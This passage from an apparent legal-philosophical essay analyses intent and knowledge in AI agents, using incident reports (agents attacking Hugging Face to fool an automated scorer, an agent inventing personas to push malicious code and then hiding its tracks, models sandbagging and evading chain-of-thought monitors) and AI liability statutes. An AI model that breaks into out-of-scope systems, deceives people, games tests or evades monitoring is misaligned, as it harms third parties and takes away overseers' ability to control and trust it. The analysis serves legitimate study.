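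We cannot tell from the intentional stance alone whether a goal belongs to the policy or to the training process. We can often predict what training will produce by supposing that the process "wants" high scores, just as biologists sometimes say that evolution "wants" offspring. But if training has finished and the villagers switch to bottled water, only the policy can respond. If training continues while the plant operates, the process might keep finding new ways to end petitions even though each successive policy acted only from habit. The owners would then have to stop the training as well as examine the policy.

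*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. It calculates how much better than chance we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a particular goal with some level of competence. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A chance prediction scores log(1/2) = −0.69 on average. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on that goal scores −0.50, so its goal-directedness is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets 0.69, and one that moves at random gets 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental.

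We can apply this measure to an AI that always dumps waste rather than disposing of it safely. If the village downstream is always occupied, the goals of maximising output and maximising deaths predict the AI's choices equally well, and both score 0.69. If the village is empty half the time, the goal of maximising deaths gives no reason to prefer either option when nobody is there, so its score falls to about 0.35, while the score for output stays at 0.69. The measure can therefore distinguish an aim from a by-product, but only if the observer has seen the AI in situations where the two goals predict different choices.

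Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective, because the observer has to specify the goal before calculating anything. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Choosing among these resembles the closeness problem of whether an AI wants people dead or only out of the way. Goals are even harder to measure in groups. If two mice each respond to what they expect the other to do, the calculation quickly becomes intractable as the number of possible decisions grows, and the same would be true of copies of an AI that respond to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well the observer's model fits the system. They may be right, but one goal can still fit better than another, as the goal of output does when the village is sometimes empty, and that may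 be all the plant's owners need to know.

### Whether language models have beliefs and goals

For language models, the answer depends partly on what beliefs and goals are. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine whether such models represent the world and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including some on which what a state represents depends on its function. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss interpretationism, on which a system can have beliefs and intentions because of patterns in its overall behaviour. They note that this view allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and intentions and does not require consciousness.

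*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. Even if this is true, it leaves open whether they can aim at harm. For example, an AI might take whatever steps are needed to end a petition even if it means nothing by the word "petition".

Anyone who attributes goals to a language model still has to say which ones. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, notes that if a person gave the same answers as a chatbot, we would assume they wanted to be cooperative. He asks whether we should assume the same of the chatbot. It might instead aim to produce the sort of answer that scored well in training. These two goals usually lead to the same answers, so to tell them apart, a tester would have to find cases where a helpful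 answer would have scored badly.

### Incentives in the objective

An engineer can learn something from the training objective before training begins. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an AI could change its expected score by influencing a particular variable. Suppose the AI could choose its effect on a variable X separately from its effects on everything else. There is an incentive over X if, for every optimal policy and some decision d,

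EU(with X as it would be under d) ≠ EU,

where EU is the expected score. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns points for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on, so the system has an incentive to influence those opinions. It might show posts that provoke strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. If opinions had no effect on clicks, there would be no incentive, even if every optimal policy changed them as a side effect.

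One proposal is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But an incentive to influence a variable is not always bad. If the plant's AI lost points for deaths, it would have an incentive to prevent them.

An instrumental control incentive over a variable is possible exactly when the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through that variable to the score. Intention requires the same chain, and Ward and colleagues also proved that for any diagram with such a chain, some choice of numbers makes the agent intend the outcome. But an incentive depends on what optimal policies could gain, while an intention depends on why the agent chose the policy it follows.

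When training has gone wrong, the trained model and its training also need different diagrams. The developers' diagram shows the score they chose, whereas Ward and colleagues' theorem about intention concerns the agent's own utility and model of the world. In version A, where the deaths are the AI's goal, there may be no arrow from the deaths to the developers' score, but there is one from the deaths to the AI's own utility. A diagram of the training objective therefore shows what training encourages but cannot rule out an intention in the trained policy.

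### Removing harm as a means

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes changing the objective to remove unwanted incentives. The method is for "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. It calculates the AI's score as if the delicate variable had developed as it would have under some default behaviour, so the AI gains nothing by influencing it.

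In the paper's illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point and the short way 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes them in. The path-specific objective scores the agent as if the person were still on the path, even if the agent pushes them off it, so an agent with this objective goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. It takes advantage of the harm but will not cause the harm in order to take advantage of it, a distinction similar to the one in Kamm's doctrine of triple effect.

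Suppose the plant's developers treat the petition as delicate. As before, the petition has a 0.3 chance of closing the plant, so under the ordinary objective sparing the villagers is worth 70 and poisoning them is worth 100. Under the path-specific objective, both are worth 70, so the AI has no reason to poison them. But if dumping waste makes production worth 105, dumping is worth 0.7 × 105 = 73.5 under the path-specific objective, so the AI dumps the waste and the villagers still die. The method removes the incentive in version B but not the one in version C, so it resembles double effect without the condition on proportion.

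Farquhar and colleagues recognise this limit and say their method is safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. In a simulated recommendation system, the method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. The villagers' health is not stable either, since the waste can kill them whatever the AI aims at.

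The designers also have to choose the default behaviour, and estimating its effects over many steps requires a good simulation or strong assumptions. Because the method changes only the objective, the policy could still learn a different goal.

### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

When a legal rule depends on a state of mind and a program acted, a court has to decide whose mind to examine. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract case. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine left the exchange with very few orders, and B2C2's program used a fallback price that its programmer had set for such situations. It sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the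 buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it.

The majority noted that the program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so they looked at what the programmer had known from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. They found that he had not set the price to exploit someone else's mistake, and Quoine's defence failed. Lord Mance dissented, preferring to ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Ashton quotes his view that "the law must be adapted to the new algorithmic programmes and artificial intelligence".

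When a system has learned its policy, determinism is a poor reason to rely on the programmer's knowledge. A trained network that always picks its highest-rated action is deterministic, but its developers may have no idea what it will do in an unusual market. The knowledge of B2C2's programmer mattered because he had considered what the program should do when there were few orders, and had chosen a price. It would still have mattered if the program had included a little randomness.

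The developer of a learned system usually chooses the objective, the training situations and the tests instead, so a court would have to ask what she knew about those. At the plant, it might ask whether she knew that the score favoured dumping, or that none of the tests included a village. If the court followed *Quoine* in considering her knowledge up to the time of the harm, it would also consider what she learned from monitoring the AI after its release. She might, for example, have learned only after the first poisoning that the score favoured dumping.

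If courts looked only at the developer's mind, the forecasting policy's knowledge would not count. Ashton points out that the law on accessories would not fill this gap, because an accessory's guilt depends on someone else's crime, and what an AI does is not legally a crime. He suggests that an intention found in an algorithm might still be evidence of its owner's state of mind, and the same could be true of foresight. A developer who deliberately avoided reading the forecasting policy's predictions might be wilfully blind. The habit policy makes no predictions about the villagers, so the complaint against its developer would be that she never checked where the waste went.

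## What tests and incidents show about purpose and knowledge in AI agents

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, so developers can often read something close to an AI agent's forecasts. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents produced a huge amount of this reasoning while breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had not asked them to attack anyone outside the test. Their reasoning is good evidence that they broke in on purpose and that some knew they had no permission, but much weaker evidence that they foresaw harm to anyone.

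### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks appear impossible. OpenAI reported in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

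The agents found a way to work out the flags without using the flaws. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, so they looked for ways to fool it. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a colleague from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the scorer did not check the records for cheating, and the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

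The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

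METR's finding fits the agents' situation better, because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible and so had little use for an answer key. But the percentages are rough, because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. An agent might also want another agent's records for either reason.

On either account, the break-in was a means to a passing score, so it would count as purposeful under the Model Penal Code. OpenAI calls the agents' actions a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test, but it seems to mean that nobody at the company intended them. In a separate summary, OpenAI describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. They did conflict with OpenAI's goal of measuring a particular skill, but the agents were still trying to pass. The expense and trouble for Hugging Face were side effects, since the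 agents would have gained just as much if Hugging Face had never noticed the break-in.

The agents' behaviour also fits Nagel's description of aiming. Some first requested access to private datasets, and when they got no reply or met an obstacle, they looked for another way in. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, as we would expect if it wanted access only as a means. (Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of time.)

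The difference between the two motives matters most for prevention. Moving the answers somewhere safer might stop an agent that is looking for solutions, but an agent that is trying to fool the scorer could attack any system that might hold information about the scorer. Telling that agent how the scorer actually works might remove its reason to attack, although in this case it would also have shown the agent how to cheat.

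The reports also draw on different evidence. METR's investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought. OpenAI could also examine how it had trained the models. It found that the main model had increasingly probed systems outside its tasks during one training run, and that this sometimes earned rewards. That finding helps explain how a habit of cheating formed, but METR's evidence relates more directly to the agents' purpose during the attack.

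### Whether the agents knew they had no permission

METR's findings strongly suggest that many of the agents understood what they were doing. The agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended, and METR found none that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were joining in, so it should continue. Some early coverage had suggested that the agents did not understand, such as Fortune's (2026) report in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task.

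The Code's definition of knowledge covers circumstances as well as results. Someone who enters a building aware that he has no permission knowingly enters without permission, even if he expects to do no damage. The agents' remarks about scope are evidence of this kind of knowledge. The second agent also comes close to what the Code calls conscious disregard, because it wrote down a reason to stop and then its reasons for going on. But METR checked for such remarks in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so the number of attackers that made them is unknown.

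The agents wrote less about harm. One noticed that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, wrote that doing so posed huge ethical risks, and chose not to. It had foreseen a particular harm and avoided it, though it kept using credentials it had no right to use.

A few agents recognised a problem and acted on it. One judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it thought this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model. If some copies could recognise and act on a problem, that is some reason to think the others could have too. A copy that never considered the matter might then look negligent compared with other copies of the same model.

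Almost none of the agents considered telling a human. METR searched all its transcripts and found three to six that did. None of those agents went on to tell a human, and one reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

### Seven hundred agents and one attack

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified, 44 were partly exploring whatever opportunities arose, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have more than one motive.

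The counterfactual test of intention gives odd results for a member of a large group. Suppose each of 700 agents has an independent 0.005 chance of finding out how the scorer works and shares whatever it learns. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.97. If one agent stays out, the chance falls by only about 0.00015. If joining took time from other things, an agent that wanted the information only for its own task would have almost no reason to join. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined, and METR did not notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

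One explanation is that many agents wanted the group to succeed. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. One reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own prospects might already be close to zero. This is only modest evidence of altruism, since the agent thought it had little to lose, but it shows that we can't assume an agent is always pursuing its own score. It would also complicate any rule that made a company liable only for what its agents did in pursuit of their assigned tasks.

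It is easiest to attribute an intention to the group itself where it had some way of making decisions. The agent that wanted to email the dataset's owner asked the board for consent or a veto, and dropped the plan when another agent objected. This resembles a committee rejecting a proposal. In another case, an agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead. It would be hard to call that a group decision.

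Hundreds of agents switched to attacking Hugging Face within hours of learning that one of them had found a way in, more in a rush than by group decision. Coordinators then divided up the work. By early on July 12, the 11 coordinators that METR ranked as most important had all stopped running, for unknown reasons. Activity fell sharply, but some of the remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face shut them out the next day, so the aim of getting in did not depend on a few leaders. The group can fairly be said to have intended the attack, but to establish what any one agent wanted or knew, an investigator would still have to read that agent's reasoning and the messages it had received.

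### Targets that an agent may take for a simulation

A mistake of fact can remove the state of mind that a crime requires. A man who takes someone else's coat from a restaurant, believing it is his own, does not steal it. An agent that attacks a real system, believing it is part of a test, could similarly lack the required state of mind. Most of the Hugging Face agents do not seem to have made this mistake. One called what it had found a "massive real" security breach, and another hesitated to email a "real researcher".

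*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the clearest example of such a mistake, which happened in a test run by Irregular, a company that tests security for AI developers. Irregular told the models to find hidden information in a simulated environment and said they had no internet access. A setup error gave them access, and the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address. A model exploited the real website, apparently believing it was part of the simulation. On this account, the model intended to break into a site as a means of finding the information, but did not intend to break into a real one. Any remaining fault would lie with the people who ran the test.

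Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Misconfiguration makes a mistake of fact possible but doesn't prove one, because a model might notice that its target is real and carry on.

*Incident Report* (August 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs in which agents had to break into a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent signs of a tendency.

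That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but a human reviewer refused. AISI says that the deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". AISI, like OpenAI, uses "by-product" to mean that nobody had asked for the behaviour. But deceiving the maintainer was a means for the agent, because its plan depended on his believing the false identities.

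AISI could not establish whether the agent thought it was dealing with real people, and calls the evidence so far mixed. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which doesn't tell us what the agent believed. When someone challenged its code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. If a person did this, we would suspect that he knew he was doing wrong, but someone taking part in a realistic hacking exercise might also hide what he had done.

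The instructions were also incomplete. They named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. The agents' conduct is therefore easier to excuse than that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Yet AISI reports similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

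| Case | Role of the harm | Did the agent note that the target was out of bounds? | Did it think the target was simulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Breaking in was a means of passing the test | Often, in the transcripts METR sampled | Probably not |
| Irregular's test | Breaking in was a means of finding hidden information | No sign that it did | Apparently |
| AISI's test | Deceiving people was a means of completing the exercise | Unclear, and the instructions left gaps | The evidence is mixed |

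The last column allows for degrees of belief. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.7 chance that a maintainer is part of the simulation. It does not know that it is deceiving a real person, but it is aware of a 0.3 chance that it is. Under the Code, this would be closer to recklessness than to an innocent mistake. An agent that never considered whether the maintainer was real could at most be negligent, if a reasonable person would have considered it.

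It would help to know whether agents behave differently when they have clear evidence that a target is real. We can't assume they would be more careful, since in *Agentic Misalignment* Claude Opus 4 used blackmail more often when it described the situation as real.

AISI published further results in September, this time from tests in which the targets really were simulated. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The Next Web reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets through their software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates do not measure how often either model would attack a target it knew to be real.

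Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI's account of independent tests in which the model sometimes asked for permission and then continued without getting human approval. A person who did this would find it hard to claim that he thought he needed no permission. The same inference is reasonable for the model, unless it had learned to ask only as a formality.

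### Reasoning, later answers and internal probes

Written reasoning is the best evidence of knowledge in these cases, partly because a language model produces each step from the text before it. When an agent wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope, that remark became one of the inputs to what it did next. The warning was therefore available to the process that chose the action, which even a minimal reading of conscious disregard requires. But this does not prove that the remark influenced the action, or that the agent continued for the reasons it gave. It might have learned to write a sentence about ethics before doing what it would have done anyway.

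The agents that attacked Hugging Face do not seem to have disguised their reasoning. METR found that many wanted to alter the records of their actions but did not seem interested in altering their chains of thought. It suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on that text. The agents wrote openly about fooling the automated scorer but rarely about evading human reviewers. Other agents have considered human reviewers more directly. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of an earlier METR report, describes one that reasoned about human review while it widened a margin of error to make a cheated result "look plausible". An agent's written reasoning can therefore help to show whom it means to deceive.

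METR's interpretation of the transcripts is less reliable than the transcripts themselves. Its investigators could not read more than a thousand very long documents in six days, so they delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code under a harmless-sounding description. A second AI reviewer wrote that this summary might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, because the other agents had approved it. Mistakes like these would tend to make the agents seem less culpable than they were.

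Investigators can also look for evidence of knowledge by questioning the model afterwards. METR could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Even when a model is available, the copy that answers is usually not the copy that acted, and it may have to work out what happened from a transcript. If it says that the attack was out of bounds, this shows that the model can recognise the problem when asked, but not that the earlier copy recognised it at the time. Such an answer is therefore better evidence for negligence than for knowledge. A denial would prove even less, since the model might be mistaken or might have learned to give answers that people like.

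Internal probes like those of Arghal, Chen and colleagues could avoid some of these difficulties. Investigators could try to train a probe to distinguish targets that a model represents as real from those it represents as simulated, then apply it to the model's internal activity just before an attack. This might help with AISI's case, where the written evidence is mixed. However, a probe that worked on simple examples might fail on a long and unusual task. Even a reliable probe would not show that the model used the information when deciding what to do. Investigators would also need access to the model's internal activity, which developers rarely give to outsiders.

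Written reasoning may become less reliable as models improve. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes tests in which researchers told GPT-6 Astra to evade the systems that monitor its chain of thought. The model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes do the same with simulated sabotage. The researchers had asked for this behaviour, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside unrelated text. It also found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But OpenAI concluded in its safety overview that it needs ways to check alignment besides reading the chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

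This weakens some inferences more than others. If an agent writes that it has no permission and then goes ahead, the remark is still evidence that it knew, but silence about permission is now weaker evidence that it didn't know. Developers could make this worse by penalising models for admitting to misconduct in their reasoning, because the models might learn to continue the misconduct without mentioning it.

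A useful check on all of these methods is to change an agent's circumstances and watch what it does. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI changed several things at once. The new instructions may have told the model something it didn't know about its limits, or made it give more weight to limits it already recognised. To separate these explanations, a tester could add only a statement that outside systems are real and off limits, and measure how much of the improvement remains. If the rate hardly fell, ignorance would be a poor explanation for the attacks.

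## How statutes and bills describe the state of mind behind AI harm

When an AI agent writes that it has no permission and breaks in anyway, investigators may conclude that it acted knowingly. A court can use that conclusion only if a law makes the agent's state of mind relevant. Legislators have not agreed on how to define intent for machines, and several American states have avoided the problem by asking what crime the AI's conduct would be if a human had done it.

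### What the crime would be if a human did it

The California Legislature's 2024 bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against "critical harms". These included mass casualties caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost.

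A year later, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, used almost the same clause. It covered a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and whose conduct, if a human did it, would be "a crime specified in the penal law that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". The harm had to include at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

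An amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) removed that reference to mental states when it repealed and replaced the whole article. The governor signed the bill on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The new text defines "catastrophic risk" partly by unsupervised conduct that either is a cyberattack or "would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human had done it. The harm must now involve more than 50 people or more than $1 billion.

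California had already enacted this definition in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two laws share it. Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the same clause, again without mentioning intent or recklessness. The Illinois law and the amended RAISE Act both take effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

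### The missing mental element

These clauses are harder to apply than they look, because murder requires a particular state of mind as well as a killing. To determine which crime the AI's conduct at the chemical plant "would constitute", one has to imagine a human opening the valve and decide what she was thinking.

We could assume that a human who acted as the AI did would have had the AI's aims and forecasts. That is the most natural reading, but it requires evidence about the AI's states, which the legislators seem to have hoped to do without. We could instead infer the human's state of mind from her conduct, as a jury often does. This works well for the agent in AISI's test that invented several people to get malicious code approved, since people rarely do that by accident. It is much less reliable for waste dumped in a river, because the person who dumped it might or might not have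 known about the affected village.

Ignoring the mental element would make the clause easy to apply, but any death the AI caused would then count as murder, including one in a car crash that no driver could have avoided. If the legislators had meant to cover every death, they could have written "death" instead of "murder".

The phrase about intent, recklessness and gross negligence mainly selected which crimes counted, by leaving out strict liability offences. It did not solve this problem, because it did not specify whether the model itself had to have the mental state. It also fitted New York badly, since the state's penal law uses the term "criminal negligence", not gross negligence. But it covered many more crimes than the four that replaced it. The table compares the two versions, assuming that the imaginary human has the AI's own aims and forecasts, that New York's definitions of the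 crimes apply, and that at least 100 villagers die.

| Case at the plant | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A and B: the AI aims at the deaths | Covered | Covered, as murder |
| C: the AI forecasts deaths at 0.999 | Covered | Probably covered, as murder by "depraved indifference" |
| C: the AI forecasts deaths at 0.2 | Covered | Doubtful, because manslaughter is not on the list |
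| C: the AI forecasts nothing, but a competent engineer would say 0.2 | Perhaps covered, as gross negligence | Probably not covered |

The amendment therefore mostly affects by-products. The other named crimes might fill part of the gap, since recklessly injuring someone can be assault in New York. In Illinois, however, assault means knowingly making someone reasonably expect to be attacked, and injuring them is battery, so "assault" in the same clause may cover different conduct in the two states.

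For now this vagueness may not matter much. The laws mainly require developers to plan for catastrophic risks, publish their plans and report incidents, and no court will convict anyone under the definition. A developer whose AI might poison a village should plan for that, whichever crime the poisoning would resemble. The clause could matter more after a disaster. A developer then has 72 hours to report harm from a catastrophic risk, and may be tempted to argue that the deaths were only manslaughter.

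A cyberattack counts without any comparison to a human's conduct. The amended Act does not define "cyberattack", so it is unclear whether the term would cover what the model did in Irregular's test. The model broke into a real website while apparently believing that the site was simulated. A human with that belief might have a defence to a hacking charge.

Another part of the amended Act describes something very close to an AI's purpose. Developers must report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception "to subvert" monitoring is a means to an end, so an engineer could apply the counterfactual test to it without deciding whether the model was guilty.

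A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, applies different mental-state standards to a model and its developer. Harm caused by the model can count as a critical harm if the model's conduct would, in a human, be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or negligence". The developer is not liable for that harm if it published the required safety documents, followed its safety protocol and did not cause the harm "intentionally or recklessly". If an AI intentionally killed 200 people, the deaths would count as a critical harm, but a developer that met the first two conditions and was only careless would not be liable.

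### "Intentionally" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information. It contains no comparison with a human. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in this offence to exclude people who got into a computer by mistake or through carelessness. The Act also has an offence of recklessly causing damage, and another of causing damage and loss that specifies no mental state for the result. Both require that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorization.

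The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 might well have met this standard if they had been people. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that reports on the attack would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Johnson (2026) quotes him in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* and explains that, under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant was "aware of the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized". Many agents wrote down such facts. But the defendant would have to be a person or a company, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

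Prosecutors might try to attribute the agents' intent to the company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks this would be "pretty hard", as Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubts that courts are ready to find criminal intent in anything that isn't human. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that a leading statement of American agency law treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as an agent. This makes it harder for a company to disown what its software did, but it doesn't help a prosecutor prove intent, because an instrument has no intent to attribute to its owner.

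The other possibility is to find the mental state in the company itself. Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, told Johnson that after a second, third or fourth hack a developer can no longer say it did not know what its agents could do. Repetition does bring a developer closer to knowledge, just as a company whose AI runs 5,000 plants can be almost certain that one of them will leak.

However, this is foresight of a side effect. Under *Woollin*, an English jury could treat such foresight as intention, but the Model Penal Code would call it knowledge. Congress chose "intentionally" over "knowingly" for this offence, so Kajunju's argument would work better under a law that required only knowledge. The argument also leaves open whether it is enough to know that some break-in will happen, without knowing whose computer or when.

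Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also thinks a criminal case would probably fail. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says the company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explains as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That is a demanding version of recklessness, close to what the Code calls knowledge. Even the Code's lower standard for recklessness would not solve the problem with the hacking law, because that law's offence of reckless damage requires intentional access.

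Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, is more optimistic about cases against companies that test their agents recklessly. But Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, has suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. Patel would thus make purpose the test, and no one has shown that any developer involved in the 2026 incidents had a criminal purpose.

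Civil claims are easier in some respects. Tokson expects disputes over negligence and strict liability, neither of which requires intent, and Calo thinks that foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard" to prove now that such attacks have begun. But victims who sue under the hacking law must meet the same mental-state requirement as prosecutors. Dickinson Wright describes a suit against OpenAI, brought by the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, that relies partly on California's computer crime law. The firm notes that state hacking laws also generally require intentional or knowing conduct.

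### Who is reckless under the AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to close this gap. According to MeriTalk, the AI Agent Accountability Act would apply parts of the hacking law to operators that "knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". Read literally, this wording attributes recklessness to the agent and requires operators to know only that they are running an agent, as almost anyone using one would.

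Hawley described his plan differently in an op-ed two days before the announcement. He wrote, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that it would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way" and companies liable when they design agents recklessly. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) also reports that the bill would cover reckless design and deployment. On this account, liability depends on whether the user or company was reckless, and the agent's state of mind is irrelevant.

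None of these reports quotes the operative clause, so they do not show which version the bill adopts. The choice would make a large difference to operators.

| | If the agent must be reckless | If the operator must be reckless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful operator's agent notes that a target is off limits and attacks it | Operator may be liable | Operator is not liable |
| An operator ignores warnings, and its agent attacks without considering the risk | Operator may escape | Operator is liable |

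The first column is hard to justify in a criminal law. It could punish a careful operator for its software's reasoning, and it would reward a careless one for using an agent that never forecasts harm. A developer could reduce its customers' legal risk by training agents not to mention risks in their reasoning. The second column avoids these results, and under it courts would judge people, which they already know how to do. Hawley's statements support the second column, but he made them before the announcement, and the bill could differ.

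The rule for developers seems clearer. MeriTalk reports that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. "Had reason to know" is the language of negligence, so the bill could send people to prison for something they should have noticed but did not. Leading developers test their models for hacking skills and could hardly deny knowing about them, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

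The bill could not support a prosecution over the Hugging Face attack, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. It also had not become law by 9 November 2026, when Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if Congress passed it.

### "Objective" or "effect" in the EU AI Act

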